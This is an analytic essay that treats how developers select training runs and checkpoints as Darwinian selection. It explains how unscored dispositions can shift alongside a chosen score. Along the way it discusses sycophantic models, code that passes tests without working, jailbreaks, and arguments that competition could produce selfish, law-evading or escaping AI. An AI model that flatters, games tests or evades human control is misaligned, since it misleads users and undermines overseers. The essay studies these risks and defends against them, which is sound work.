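# Methodical and unconscious selection in the choice of training runs and checkpoints

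## What breeders select and what model developers select

In *The Origin of Species* (1859), Charles Darwin distinguished two ways in which people change domestic animals and plants, methodical selection and unconscious selection. A breeder selects methodically when he chooses the parents of each generation to reach a particular result, such as a cow that gives richer milk. He selects unconsciously when he breeds from his best animals without intending to change the breed. Darwin held that unconscious selection, continued long enough, also changes the breed. He also observed that traits vary together, so a breeder who alters one trait usually alters others he paid no attention to.

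AI developers make choices that resemble a breeder's. They train many versions of a model, discard most and release a few, choosing mainly by scores such as how well a version predicts text or how many programming problems it solves. A released model also has dispositions, which are stable tendencies to act a certain way in certain circumstances. One example is a tendency to agree with users who are wrong. Developers score some dispositions and never think of others. If Darwin's account of breeding carries over, choices that developers make for one reason could give a model dispositions that nobody intended.

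### From many candidates to one release

A language model computes its predictions from a very large set of numbers, its weights. Training usually starts from random weights. At each step, a program feeds the model a batch of text, measures the error in its predictions (the loss) and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Training a large model takes hundreds of thousands of steps. A run is one complete execution of this procedure, with its own settings and random seed. The seed is a number from which the computer generates whatever the run leaves to chance, mainly the starting weights and the order of the training texts.

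Two runs with the same recipe and different seeds are something like littermates. The seed sets both the starting weights and the data order, but researchers can separate these effects. The reruns in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) took their starting weights from the seed of one released run and their data order from the seed of another. Such siblings can be very hard to tell apart by their performance on text held back from training. Late in training, a rerun that shared its starting weights with a released run stayed within 0.0101 of the released runs' average loss, which ended at about 2.66. According to the paper's title, however, the models break on different jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse.

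A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in a training run. Developers save checkpoints so that they don't lose the whole run in a crash, and because the last checkpoint is not always the best. They compare checkpoints or runs using evaluations, which are fixed tests that measure either the loss on held-back text (validation loss) or the share of correct answers on a public set of problems (a benchmark). A candidate is any run or checkpoint that a developer could keep, continue or release. The selection criterion is the score, test or judgement that the developer actually uses to keep or discard a candidate, which may differ from the one the developer would state.

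Few developers publish what they discard. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) does so for six models built at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. For the largest, which has about 375 billion weights, the team began discarding options before the main run. To choose the batch size (the amount of text per training step), it trained small models of three widths at two batch sizes each. It tried nine learning rates, which set how far each step moves the weights, for each pairing of width and batch size, making 54 combinations in all, and kept the best rate for each pairing. The team carried over only settings from these trials, not weights. Halving the batch lowered the training loss by 2.7 to 5.1 percent across the three widths. On validation text, the smaller batch did 1.1 percent better at one width, 0.4 percent better at another and 0.1 percent worse at the third, and the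 team chose it for the main run.

The main run then lasted 450,000 steps and used 15.1 trillion tokens, or word fragments. The team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps and deleted older ones, usually keeping one in every 5,000 steps for evaluation. A monitoring program checked the training loss every half hour. If the loss stayed above 0.97 for ten steps in a row and peaked above 1.2, the program restarted the run from the last checkpoint before the trouble, discarding all later training. In the first of the run's two phases, the team counted 29 rewinds of more than 250 steps, the deepest of 4,217 steps. About 69 percent of the loss spikes in that phase, and 35 percent in the second, were in stretches of training that a rewind later erased. The monitor used only the training loss, so no other difference between an erased stretch and its replacement affected the decision to rewind.

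At the end of this run the team averaged the weights of four of the last checkpoints rather than picking one. It trained the result further on longer documents and more carefully chosen data, then made five specialised copies of the final checkpoint from that stage, including one for search and one for tool use. It trained each copy by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and training strengthens whatever scored well. The team merged the five into one model, tested it, trained it once more on its weak spots, checked it for safety and released it.

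Other projects choose a single checkpoint. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) computed the validation loss every 100 steps and kept the checkpoint where it was lowest. Many developers also use early stopping, which ends a run once the validation score stops improving, so later checkpoints are never produced. The Nepali project let its runs finish and chose afterwards. For *PragReST* (2026), a method for training models to grasp implied meanings, the researchers saved a checkpoint at every step and picked the one with the highest accuracy on new questions. They graded those questions by the same rule that had supplied the reward in training, so the choice of checkpoint favored the same behavior that training had rewarded.

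*From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026) sets out a speech-recognition workflow in which developers take the checkpoint with the lowest word error rate on validation recordings, "not the newest file". They then test it on separate recordings and compare it with the "incumbent champion", the best model so far.

Whole runs fail too, and the developer has to decide what counts as failure. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes eight models that differed only in starting weights and data order. Five ended with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error that rises with the loss) between 19.0 and 19.7, and three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. The researchers excluded those three on quality alone, before computing any of the measures they wanted to study. In the Nepali project, one run's validation loss jumped from 1.46 to 6.99 within 100 steps and then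 recovered. That project's researchers disclose that they wrote the rule excluding this run only after seeing its test scores.

Some candidates are lost by accident rather than by selection, much as a breeder might lose a ram to a storm. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) reports that a fault in saving ruined the checkpoint at step 3,009 of a 120-billion-weight model, so the developers continued from step 2,909.

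The last decision is whether to release, and developers may make it by personal judgement instead of a written rule. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes such a case for a Tamil language model, whose developers had fixed their rule in advance. A checkpoint qualified if it translated about as well as an earlier one, used software tools no worse, and passed every test question about its own identity and about crises. Among those that qualified, the developers would take the earliest whose chat score came within two points of the best. No checkpoint qualified. Those from step 700 to step 1,029 failed a single identity question, in which a user falsely asserts that the model has already said it is Gemma (a Google model), and the model goes along with it. The developers waived that question, which made step 700 the finalist. It passed the automatic checks, but a manual reading of its answers found that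 some old failures had disappeared and some new ones had appeared. The first author then chose the release checkpoint. The released model still fails the identity question, but its developers knew this and accepted it, so neither of Darwin's explanations for unintended traits applies.

### Darwin's breeders

Darwin returned to the subject in chapters XX and XXI of *The Variation of Animals and Plants Under Domestication* (1868), where he defines methodical selection as the work of a man who tries to modify a breed "according to some predetermined standard". A Mr. Tollet, who wanted more cheese from his cattle, tested their milk with a lactometer and raised the yield by a third in eight years. In Saxony, sheep-classifiers placed each merino lamb on a table, examined its wool and form, and marked the finest. They examined those again at a year old and a third time some months later, when they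 rejected any with the slightest blemish. They bred these sheep almost exclusively for fine wool. After judges at poultry shows ordered that the Spanish cock have an upright comb, all good birds had one within four or five years. Darwin adds that judges order only traits that already appear occasionally.

Darwin's example of an unconscious selector is a man who keeps pointers. This man gets the best dogs he can and then breeds from the best of his own, but "he has no wish or expectation of permanently altering the breed". In the first two editions of the *Origin*, Darwin wrote that he could not doubt that this process, over centuries, would modify any breed. From 1861 he wrote "we may infer" instead, and "Unconscious Selection" became a heading only in 1866, according to the comparison of editions at Darwin Online. The pointer is weak evidence for the process, since by Darwin's own account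 crosses with the foxhound were believed to have caused most of the change in the breed.

The Leicester sheep are a better example. Two breeders, Buckley and Burgess, each kept a flock descended from the stock of Robert Bakewell, the best-known improver of the previous century. Both bred purely from that stock for more than fifty years, and nobody who knew the subject suspected either of bringing in outside blood. Yet the flocks came to look like quite different varieties, which neither man could have expected or even wanted. Darwin's explanation is that when a breeder decides year after year which animals to save and which to kill, his own frame of mind almost inevitably influences the stock. Two closed flocks would also diverge somewhat by chance, and we can't separate the two causes in this example.

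Once a variety was well established, nurserymen only went over the seed-beds and pulled up the "rogues", the plants that deviated from the standard. Animal breeders do the same when they keep their worst animals from breeding, and so did a law under Henry VIII that ordered the destruction of undersized mares. Culling is the general word for discarding the candidates that fall below a standard, as opposed to picking the single best. The loss monitor on the K2 run was a tool for culling. Darwin calls culling the reverse of ordinary selection and says that it leads to the same general result.

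Darwin did not draw a sharp line between methodical and unconscious selection. In his account of the first fantail pigeon, some fancier noticed a bird with a slightly larger tail than usual, perhaps with only fourteen somewhat spread feathers, and bred from it on purpose to get more like it. He was not trying to make a fantail, since he had never seen one and could not have imagined what the bird's descendants would become. His choice was deliberate with respect to the next generation and unconscious with respect to the hundredth, so whether a choice counts as unconscious depends on which result is in question.

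Darwin also says that breeders can hardly select any deviation of structure that is not "externally visible", and that they rarely care about what is internal. Tests such as the lactometer let breeders get around this limit a little. Another test, which Darwin quotes from a writer on poultry, was to buy two young brother cocks, cook one, and breed from the other if the first tasted good. Evaluations serve the same purpose for model developers. Developers can inspect a model's weights, but nobody can read most dispositions from them, so developers select on whatever behaviour their tests happen to bring out.

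### Unconscious selection and correlated traits

Darwin's wording makes it easy to confuse unconscious selection with the unintended side effects of selection. When he introduces what he calls the correlation of growth, he writes that a man who goes on selecting any peculiarity "will almost certainly unconsciously modify other parts of the structure". Here "unconsciously" describes the side effect, and the man may still be selecting the peculiarity itself methodically.

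Selection is unconscious when the breeder chooses individuals deliberately but has no aim for the breed. The trait that changes may be the one he chose by. The gardeners of classical times always grew the best pear they could get, and pears slowly improved, though no gardener foresaw how far. Selection can also change traits the breeder did not choose by. Growers of the garden stock, *Matthiola*, selected it solely for its flowers, yet Darwin reports that the seeds of the varieties differ greatly in colour and somewhat in size. Geneticists now call this a correlated response, a change in one trait caused by selecting on another trait that varies with it. It can accompany either methodical or unconscious selection. Asking the breeder about his intentions would show whether selection was unconscious, but finding the correlated response would require examining the seeds.

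Either kind of selection can change a breed only if offspring inherit from the individuals the breeder kept. Models inherit when a developer starts a new one from the weights of an old one. *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch* (2011) calls its procedure for choosing models "breeding". Training one network took weeks, so the researchers started new networks from what earlier ones had learned. The Kenyan speech project may continue training from its best intermediate model too. Developers also reuse data and training recipes from one model to the next. A series of models connected in any of these ways is a lineage.

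*No Such Thing as a General Learner*, published in 2024, describes something close to unconscious selection across a whole field. Researchers publish benchmark results, the winning model attracts the most attention and follow-up work, and the next round of models is built by modifying it. After many rounds, the paper argues, language models have become increasingly specialised for learning language. This matters to linguists who ask whether a learner with no built-in bent for language could acquire a language, because a model descended from many winners at language tasks is not a neutral test of that question. Researchers need not have intended to produce a specialised learner. Each took the best model available, as the keeper of pointers took the best dog. The comparison is imperfect because researchers do want the next model to beat the last, and they select methodically for the benchmark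 score. In this they are more like the first fancier of fantails than a man with no plans for his dogs. The argument also rests on the history of the field, without an experiment comparing selected and unselected architectures.

ChatGPT provides an example of correlation. OpenAI used rewards to train its models for a "Nerdy" personality that it wanted to offer users. In *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026), OpenAI explained that it had unknowingly given particularly high rewards to metaphors about creatures. From GPT-5.1 onwards, its models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. According to *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* (The Decoder, 2026), mentions of "goblin" rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of the "goblin" mentions, and a feedback loop in training spread the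 habit to other modes. OpenAI had shaped the personality methodically but changed the metaphors without knowing it. Developers usually find a fault when an evaluation collapses or a training metric jumps, and neither had happened, although the goblins were visible in the answers.

This case is a less clear example of a correlated response than the seeds of *Matthiola*, because the reward itself favoured creatures. Within the Nerdy mode, creatures were therefore part of what was selected for, though OpenAI did not intend this. Their spread to other modes is closer to a correlated response. The rewards also acted on single answers during training, whereas a developer who picks a checkpoint chooses among whole models. *Through the Looking Glass*, a study of how legible a model's inner workings are, gives a small example of selection among whole models. It excluded three of eight runs for high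 perplexity, and it found that a collapsed model appears more legible. Excluding models for high perplexity therefore tends to lower the average legibility of those that remain, even when nobody considers legibility in the choice.

Most of the breeder's terms have a counterpart in model development, and several of the pairings are open to dispute.

| Breeding | Model development | Open to dispute? |
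|---|---|---|
| Individual animal or plant | Candidate (a run or a checkpoint) | Yes, for checkpoints: those of one run resemble a single animal at several ages |
| Breed or strain | Lineage | Yes: weights copy exactly, while people choose which data and recipes to pass on |
| Points of the breed | Selection criterion | Little |
| Pulling up "rogues" | Culling of failed runs; rewinding after a loss spike | Yes, for rewinding: the same run goes on afterwards |
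| Methodical selection | Choosing for a target fixed in advance | Little |
| Unconscious selection | Building on whichever model now scores best | Yes: developers usually intend the next model to be better |
| Correlation of growth | A disposition that shifts along with a score | Yes, where rewards during training cause the shift |
| Crossing | Merging or averaging weights | Yes: the merged models often come from a single run or a single parent |
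| Externally visible characters | Behaviour that evaluations bring out | Partly: developers can also inspect the weights, with difficulty |

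## Whether choosing among models is selection, and what it selects for

A population can evolve by selection if it meets three conditions, which the geneticist Richard Lewontin published in 1970 and the philosophers Boudry and Friederich quote in their discussion of AI, *The Selfish Machine?*. Individuals must differ from one another (variation), some kinds must survive and reproduce at higher rates than others (differential success), and offspring must tend to do well if their parents did (heredity). These conditions don't mention genes or purposes, so a herd that meets them will change whether a hard winter or a farmer who tests their milk decides which cows have calves.

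### Candidates as a population

Candidates within a single project vary, as the eight models in *Through the Looking Glass* did, and they differ in success, since developers keep some and delete others. But there are fewer full-size candidates than the comparison with a herd suggests. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a developer gets more from a given amount of computing by training one big model than by splitting it among many tiny ones. Developers use small models to tune the recipe beforehand, as K2's developers did. Much of the variation is therefore among trial models that nobody would release.

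Heredity is harder to establish. Many of the checkpoints that developers keep leave no offspring, just like the ones they discard. The Nepali project's best checkpoint, for example, will have none unless somebody trains another model from it. Heredity requires a later model to take something from an earlier one, and what it takes determines which traits can be passed on. An important case is a disposition that one run has only because of its random seed and that its sibling runs lack.

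| What the later model reuses | What can pass on | Can an accident of one seed pass on? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Almost everything, until further training changes it | Yes |
| Answers, by distillation (training a new model to imitate an old one) | Whatever the answers reveal | Yes, if the answers reveal it |
| Data that people wrote or collected | What models in general learn from that data | No |
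| Recipe, such as settings and rewards | What the recipe tends to produce | No |

Suppose a developer trains eight sibling models from one recipe, releases the best, and reuses only the recipe for the next model. Because the recipe doesn't include what made the winner differ from the other seven, the next eight siblings will vary around the same average. The developer could repeat this for years without changing that average. If the developer instead continues training from the winner's weights, every later model starts with the winner's peculiarities.

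The K2 project's small trials passed on only their settings. Within the main run, each stretch of training inherited the weights from the one before, so all training after a rewind built on whatever the replacement stretch had done to the model.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, holds that heredity, which he calls retention, needs only some similarity between one generation and the next. He argues that it occurs even when developers train from scratch, because they reuse architectures, datasets and training environments that worked. That is right for recipes, but this heredity is weaker than copying because the seed's contribution is lost each time. Boudry and Friederich add that developers borrow freely from one another and sometimes replace a whole design, so AI lineages don't form a simple branching tree. A trait in this year's model may come from a competitor's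 published method rather than from the developer's own earlier choices.

Gibson (2025), in *Conceptual Revision*, argues that Darwin used unconscious selection to show that a breeder could make a new variety without strictly controlling which animals mated. Many of Darwin's contemporaries believed this control was necessary. In Darwin's example, people who never think about inheritance protect their most useful animals in a famine. Those animals leave more young, so the breed changes even though the animals cross freely. Model lineages can change in the same way, without anyone planning it, if developers build more often on models that did well.

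### When the developer chooses only once

Developers often choose a checkpoint, release it and never reuse it. In a 1983 paper on measuring selection, the evolutionary biologists Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold distinguished the change that selection makes within a generation from the response in the next generation, which is the only part that requires heredity. If a hawk eats the slower half of a population of mice, the survivors are immediately faster on average, whether or not their young inherit that speed.

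A released model has been chosen over other candidates, so a single choice can change the dispositions users encounter, even without heredity. But the effects of a single choice can't accumulate. The fantail pigeons Darwin described took many generations of choices to breed, and a breeder who chose once among eight pigeons would have got only the best tail of the eight. Similarly, a developer who chooses once can only get a disposition that at least one candidate already has.

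When a developer chooses only once, luck can also have a large effect on the result. Suppose three of ten candidate models tend to agree with users who are wrong, and this tendency is unrelated to the score. A developer who releases the top scorer has a three in ten chance of releasing a model that flatters users. If that happens, the choice explains why this model reached the public, but choosing by score did not make flattery more likely. If other developers then build on its weights, the accidental trait could become universal, which biologists call a founder effect. We would need to know that high scorers flatter more often than low scorers before blaming the criterion.

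### Selection of and selection for

In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher Elliott Sober used a child's toy to distinguish the things a selection process lets through from the reason it lets them through. The toy is a closed container with several levels, each with smaller holes than the one above. It holds balls of different sizes, and each size has its own colour. The smallest balls are green, and they end up at the bottom when a child shakes the toy. Sober says there was selection *of* green balls, because they came through. But the selection was *for* small size, not for being green, because they got through by being small.

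A simple experiment would confirm this. If we paint a small ball red, it still falls to the bottom, and if we paint a large ball green, it stays at the top. We can't learn this just by watching the original toy, because all of its small balls are green and none of its other balls are. We have to separate size from color, or know how the holes work.

In 2010 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini used cases like this to attack Darwin. Their book *What Darwin Got Wrong* considers traits that always occur together. A frog that snaps at flies also snaps at small dark moving dots. If all the dots in its pond are flies, a frog that catches one catches the other, and we can't tell from the number of surviving frogs which of the two natural selection favoured. To say that it favoured catching flies is to make a claim about what would have happened if flies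 and dots had not always occurred together. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini thought that only a mind that had flies in view and not dots, or a general law about which traits succeed, could settle such a question. They argued that no such laws exist, because whether a trait helps depends on everything else about the animal and its surroundings. Since nature has no mind, they concluded that natural selection cannot select for one such trait rather than the other. A breeder can, because a breeder has something in mind, and on their account Darwin's comparison with breeders hid the difficulty.

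Sober replied that selection for a trait depends on what causes success, and that causes can operate without anyone thinking about them. His toy has no mind, and it selects for size. Ned Block and Philip Kitcher, reviewing the book in the same year, made a similar point: when two traits go together, one may cause success while the other has no effect. We also don't need a universal law to say what made the difference in one pond. The argument Sober was answering keeps some force where two descriptions are so close that no experiment could distinguish them, but then it is hard to see why the answer would matter.

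Model development gives another reason to doubt that a mind determines what selection is for. Developers have minds, so by Fodor's reasoning their intentions should determine what they select for. OpenAI intended the rewards that led to the goblins to produce a Nerdy personality, but those rewards selected for creature metaphors. Its intention influenced training only through the rewards it built.

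When a person makes the final choice by judgement, as the Tamil model's first author did, that person's mind is part of the selection process, but their stated reasons may still be incomplete. Buckley and Burgess could presumably have said what they liked in a Leicester sheep, yet their flocks diverged in ways that neither expected.

### What a benchmark selects for

A developer who wants a model that writes working code for customers might choose among candidates by their scores on a benchmark of programming problems, where a program runs each model's code against a set of tests and counts the problems solved. A model can pass the tests by understanding the problem, because its training data included the solution, or by writing code that suits the tests and fails elsewhere. Each raises the score equally, so choosing by score selects for all of these abilities, including the unwanted ones.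 The chosen model may also have traits that don't affect the score. For example, the higher-scoring candidates may also write longer comments or ask the customer fewer questions before they start.

For some of these traits, a developer can do the equivalent of painting the balls. They can delete the comments from the code and run the tests again. If the score stays the same, the long comments did not affect it and merely accompanied success. Testing whether reluctance to ask questions affects the score is harder, because the developer would have to train a version of the model that asks more, and the extra training might change other things too.

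How a developer should deal with an unwanted trait depends on whether the selection criterion rewards the trait itself or something that accompanies it. If the criterion rewards the trait, as it does when code scores well merely for suiting the tests, the developer can repair the criterion. If the trait only accompanies what is rewarded, repairing the criterion will not help, because the trait never affected the score. The developer must then score the trait separately or find candidates that do well without it.

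*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the selection criterion is fully known. Each population had twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. An agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, it paid one unit for each token it produced. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one took its place, with a prompt rewritten from that of one of the five most profitable agents. Nobody told the agents about the payments or gave them any feedback.

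Over ten repetitions, average token use in this market fell from 309 to 160 per problem, and accuracy fell from 37 to 10 percent. The surviving prompts contained instructions such as "You are a silent calculator". Payment did not depend on accuracy, so an agent that gave short, correct answers would have earned as much as one that gave short, wrong ones. The market therefore selected for brevity, and inaccuracy was a side effect. Agents that were both brief and accurate were scarce because the model calculates better when it writes out its working. Across all 1,751 agents in the experiment, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82.

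Rewriting a prompt can also change behaviour without selection, so Pilgrim and colleagues ran a neutral population in which a random draw decided which agents to replace and which to copy. Accuracy there rose from 38 to 67 percent, although with ten runs this could be chance. The drop to 10 percent therefore went against whatever drift there was. A third market fined agents for wrong answers and charged nothing for tokens. Accuracy rose to 94 percent and token use rose from 312 to 443, which looks like the same correlation in the other direction. But token use also rose in the neutral population, to 383, and the difference between the two populations was not statistically significant. Without the neutral population, a reader could easily have credited the whole rise to selection.

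The experiment meets all of Lewontin's conditions, with prompts in place of genes. It did not involve choosing among weights, and the task was artificially simple. Selection was also strong, since in eight of the ten runs that charged for tokens, every agent alive at the end descended from a single founder.

### Natural selection or domestication

Much of the interest in Lewontin's conditions comes from a dispute about whether AI will become dangerous. Hendrycks, who works at the Center for AI Safety, argues that AI systems will meet the conditions and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. By selfish he means that a system spreads its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. In his account, competition drives this process. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it. Companies that use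 the first kind of agent do better, and their rivals copy them. Hendrycks expects AI generations to be short, so these changes could soon add up.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they deny that selfishness follows. Wild animals tend to be selfish because those that look after themselves have more offspring. People kill dogs that attack them, or keep them from breeding, and many breeds have become meek as a result. Both populations meet Lewontin's conditions, but humans control how dogs reproduce, which is what Boudry and Friederich mean by domestication. By that definition current AI is domesticated, since humans decide which systems to develop, approve and release. GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself in the wild. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that escaped this control and competed to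 reproduce would be a grave danger.

They also warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". An army that selects the most lethal targeting system is domesticating it, and breeders made some dogs vicious on purpose. But their claim that in domesticated evolution "everything depends on the desires of the breeders" is too strong. Later in the same paper they mention growers who knew nothing of genes and bred new varieties of potato that turned out to be poisonous, which none of them wanted. The result of breeding depends on what the breeder's test responds to and on whatever traits vary with that, and the breeder's desires affect only the test.

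In *Evolvable AI*, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, quotes their related objection to taking comfort from farm animals. They argue that farmers selected traits such as fur colour or the taste of milk, which did not affect whether people could control the animals, whereas developers select AI for cognitive capacity, and humans control animals largely because humans are cleverer.

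Boudry answers that chess programs have far outstripped grandmasters and are no harder to control. The comparison is weak, because a chess program's rating improves only when it plays better chess. A general model that carries out long tasks scores better if it persists and finds ways around obstacles, and both habits could plausibly make it harder to stop. Boudry replies more convincingly to Müller and colleagues, who object that no one is in charge because users, hobbyists and competitors all shape which open models spread. He says that thousands of farmers, often choosing unconsciously, produced the old crops and dog breeds, and that many choosers with different tastes need not push a species in one direction. In *What Does AI Want?*, he also responds to their complaint that developers will have to judge complex AI by its outward behaviour, saying that breeders always had to do the same.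 They did, but this is also why they were so often surprised by other traits that came with the ones they chose.

A more hopeful comparison likens all of training, not only the choice among finished models, to selective breeding. It is a response to writers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who compare training with natural selection and expect it to go wrong as evolution's "goal" of reproduction did when humans invented contraception. On the hopeful view, developers pick training texts and design rewards much as breeders decide which behaviour to favour and in what surroundings, and breeding produced dogs, which are mostly gentle with people. Proponents expect training to do better still, because gradient descent adjusts every weight step by step and need not wait for a lucky mutation.

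Even if this argument works as a defence of training, it offers little reassurance about the choice of runs and checkpoints. The claimed advantage of gradient descent is precision, which a developer choosing among finished models lacks, because they must take or leave each model with all its dispositions. Dogs are also a doubtful precedent, because people bred them for generations by how they behaved towards people, and a developer who picks a checkpoint by its validation loss isn't testing for that.

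Lewis Hammond and colleagues divide the process differently in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), likening gradient descent to the development of a single organism and developers' choices to evolution. This fits the choice of runs best, since picking among completed runs resembles picking among grown animals. Picking a checkpoint within a run is more like choosing a stage in one organism's development, unless the developer trains new models from that checkpoint, which is like growing new plants from a cutting.

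The fit with biological evolution is still imperfect, because models that inherit weights also inherit what earlier models learned, whereas animals do not pass on what they learn in their lifetimes. A notice about *Evolvable AI* from HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network, mentions this inheritance of acquired traits. Developers also change recipes deliberately, whereas mutations are random. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) treats such directed design as the main difference between biological evolution and a future in which AI systems design their successors.

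Domestication is the better description of how developers choose among runs and checkpoints today. People do the choosing, over few generations, and which traits are inherited depends on what they happen to reuse. The slow build-up of selfishness that Hendrycks fears would need a long lineage in which weights or answers carried each small change forward, and most checkpoint choices are not part of such a lineage. He is right, however, that a harmful trait can spread without anyone intending it, and this can happen under domestication too, even when the people in charge don't want it.

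### Effects that developers foresee

Suppose a team picks checkpoints by a benchmark and then learns that the high scorers agree more often with users who are wrong. The team decides that the score matters more and carries on. It picks the same checkpoint it would have picked without knowing this, and that checkpoint flatters users just as much. Flattery still doesn't raise a checkpoint's score, so in Sober's terms there is still selection of flatterers but no selection for flattery.

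The selection is no longer unconscious, though, because the team expects a flattering model without wanting one, whereas Darwin's keeper of pointers had "no wish or expectation" of altering the breed. It isn't methodical either, since the team isn't trying to produce flattery. Jeremy Bentham called such a consequence obliquely intentional, meaning that a person foresees it but it forms no part of the reason for acting.

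In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman proposed a way to tell intended results from merely foreseen ones. People who intend a result, unlike those who merely foresee it, keep track of whether it is coming about and change their plans if it isn't. Suppose the team's next high-scoring checkpoint didn't flatter anyone. If the team would release it gladly, or without caring, it never intended the flattery. If it would go back for a more flattering checkpoint because flattered users return more often, flattery has become one of its aims.

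One person can therefore intend an effect that another only foresees and a third does not foresee. Pilgrim and colleagues knew beforehand that models calculate better when they write out their working, and they chose the task to show a change in a trait that was not part of the selection criterion. The collapse in accuracy was part of their purpose. A company that has read their paper and still keeps agents solely for using few tokens foresees the loss of accuracy without wanting it. A company that had never heard of the connection would not foresee the loss, like OpenAI before it found out about the goblins.

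Once a team foresees a side effect, it may still be true that nobody aimed at it, but that fact explains less. Before the team discovered that flattery went with higher scores, this correlation and the choice by score were enough to explain why users got a flattering model. After the discovery, the explanation must include the team's decision to accept flattery to get the score, when it could have added a test for flattery or trained more candidates. The developers of the Tamil model made a decision of this kind when they waived the identity question and released a model that fails it.

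In a large company, one group may have measured a correlation between flattery and benchmark score while another group picks the top-scoring checkpoint without having seen that result. Whether the company foresaw the effect on flattery then depends on who had seen the result by then.

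## How choosing on one score shifts traits nobody scored

Suppose a team trains 20 candidates from one recipe and releases the one with the highest score on a coding benchmark. Nobody measures how often the candidates flatter users by agreeing with them when they are wrong. Candidates from this recipe that code well also tend to flatter more, with a correlation of 0.4. Correlations run from −1 to 1, where 0 means that a high score goes with neither more nor less flattery on average, and 1 means that the two rise exactly in step.

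The released model will probably flatter users more than a candidate picked at random, with an expected difference of about 0.75 standard deviations. The standard deviation measures spread, and in a normal (bell-shaped) distribution about two thirds of the candidates lie within one standard deviation of the average. The 20 candidates and the 0.4 are invented, but the method comes from animal breeding, where geneticists use it to predict how a herd will change.

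### The breeder's equation and correlated response

The simplest prediction concerns the trait that the breeder selects:

R = h² × S

The selection differential, S, is the average of the chosen parents minus the average of the whole flock. The response, R, is the average of their offspring minus the flock's old average. The heritability, h², is the share of the trait's variance (the square of its standard deviation) that comes from genetic differences parents pass on. Suppose fleeces average 4 kg with a standard deviation of 0.5 kg, and a shepherd breeds only from the tenth of the flock with the heaviest fleeces. Those animals average 4.88 kg, so S is 0.88 kg. If the heritability is 0.4, R is 0.4 × 0.88, or about 0.35 kg, and the lambs' fleeces will average about 4.35 kg. The rest of the parents' advantage came from good pasture, luck and other things that lambs don't inherit.

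Breeders often write S as i × σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the trait and i is the selection intensity, the parents' advantage in standard deviations. For a normally distributed trait, i depends only on the fraction of candidates kept. *Cost and accuracy of advanced breeding trial designs in apple* uses i = 1.76 for keeping the best tenth and i = 2.06 for keeping the best twentieth.

A second formula predicts the change in a trait Y when the breeder selects only on a trait X:

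CR = i × h × r × σ(Y)

- CR is the correlated response, the change in the average of Y from one generation to the next.
- i is the intensity of selection on X.
- h is the square root of the heritability of X. It measures accuracy, meaning how well an animal's own record reveals the genes it will pass on.
- r is the genetic correlation, which measures how closely the inherited influences on X go with those on Y.
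- σ(Y) is the standard deviation of the inherited part of Y.

*Genetic Parameters of Methane Emission, Feed Efficiency, Feeding Behaviour, and Growth Traits* applies this formula to beef cattle and divides the result by a ten-year generation interval to get the change per year. *Genetic parameters and potential of reducing tail and ear damage in pigs* uses a shorter version, which measures each change in standard deviations of the inherited part of that trait. The correlated response is then the direct response times the genetic correlation. The shepherd's flock gains 1.11 of these units in fleece weight, so a trait with a genetic correlation of 0.5 to fleece weight gains 0.56, even if the shepherd has never looked at it.

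The shepherd can't detect this by weighing fleeces. *The genetic correlation between feed conversion ratio and growth rate* models a fish-breeding programme that selects only for growth. Growth improved by the same amount whatever its correlation with feed conversion (the feed a fish needs per unit of weight gained), and only the change in feed conversion depended on that correlation. Likewise, a benchmark score rises by the same amount whether or not flattery rises with it.

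Breeders also use correlated responses on purpose, and the same formula applies whether or not anyone wants the second trait. The apple researchers calculated how much choosing trees by instrument readings of their fruit would improve qualities that tasters perceive, such as crispness and sweetness. Developers do something similar when they choose a model for its high coding score in the hope that it will please customers.

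### One choice among 20 candidates

A developer who chooses a run or checkpoint once and builds nothing on it has no offspring to consider, so heritability is not needed and the result takes only a few steps to derive.

Measure the coding score and flattery in standard deviations from the average candidate. If the relation between them follows a straight line, each candidate's flattery is 0.4 times its score plus a remainder that has nothing to do with the score. The team chooses by score alone, so its choice doesn't favour high or low remainders, and the winner's remainder is zero on average. The winner's expected flattery is therefore 0.4 times its expected score. In general:

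expected shift in the unscored trait = r × m(n)

Here r is the ordinary correlation between the score and the unscored trait among the candidates. The expected maximum, m(n), is the average value of the largest of n independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (Pham, 2020) states the same result for draws of any rank and traces it to the statisticians David and Galambos. Pham studies fast searching of large data sets, where the same problem arises because he sorts pairs of numbers by one member and needs to know the other.

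The expected maximum comes from an integral that *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) sets out in its general form:

m(n) = n ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx

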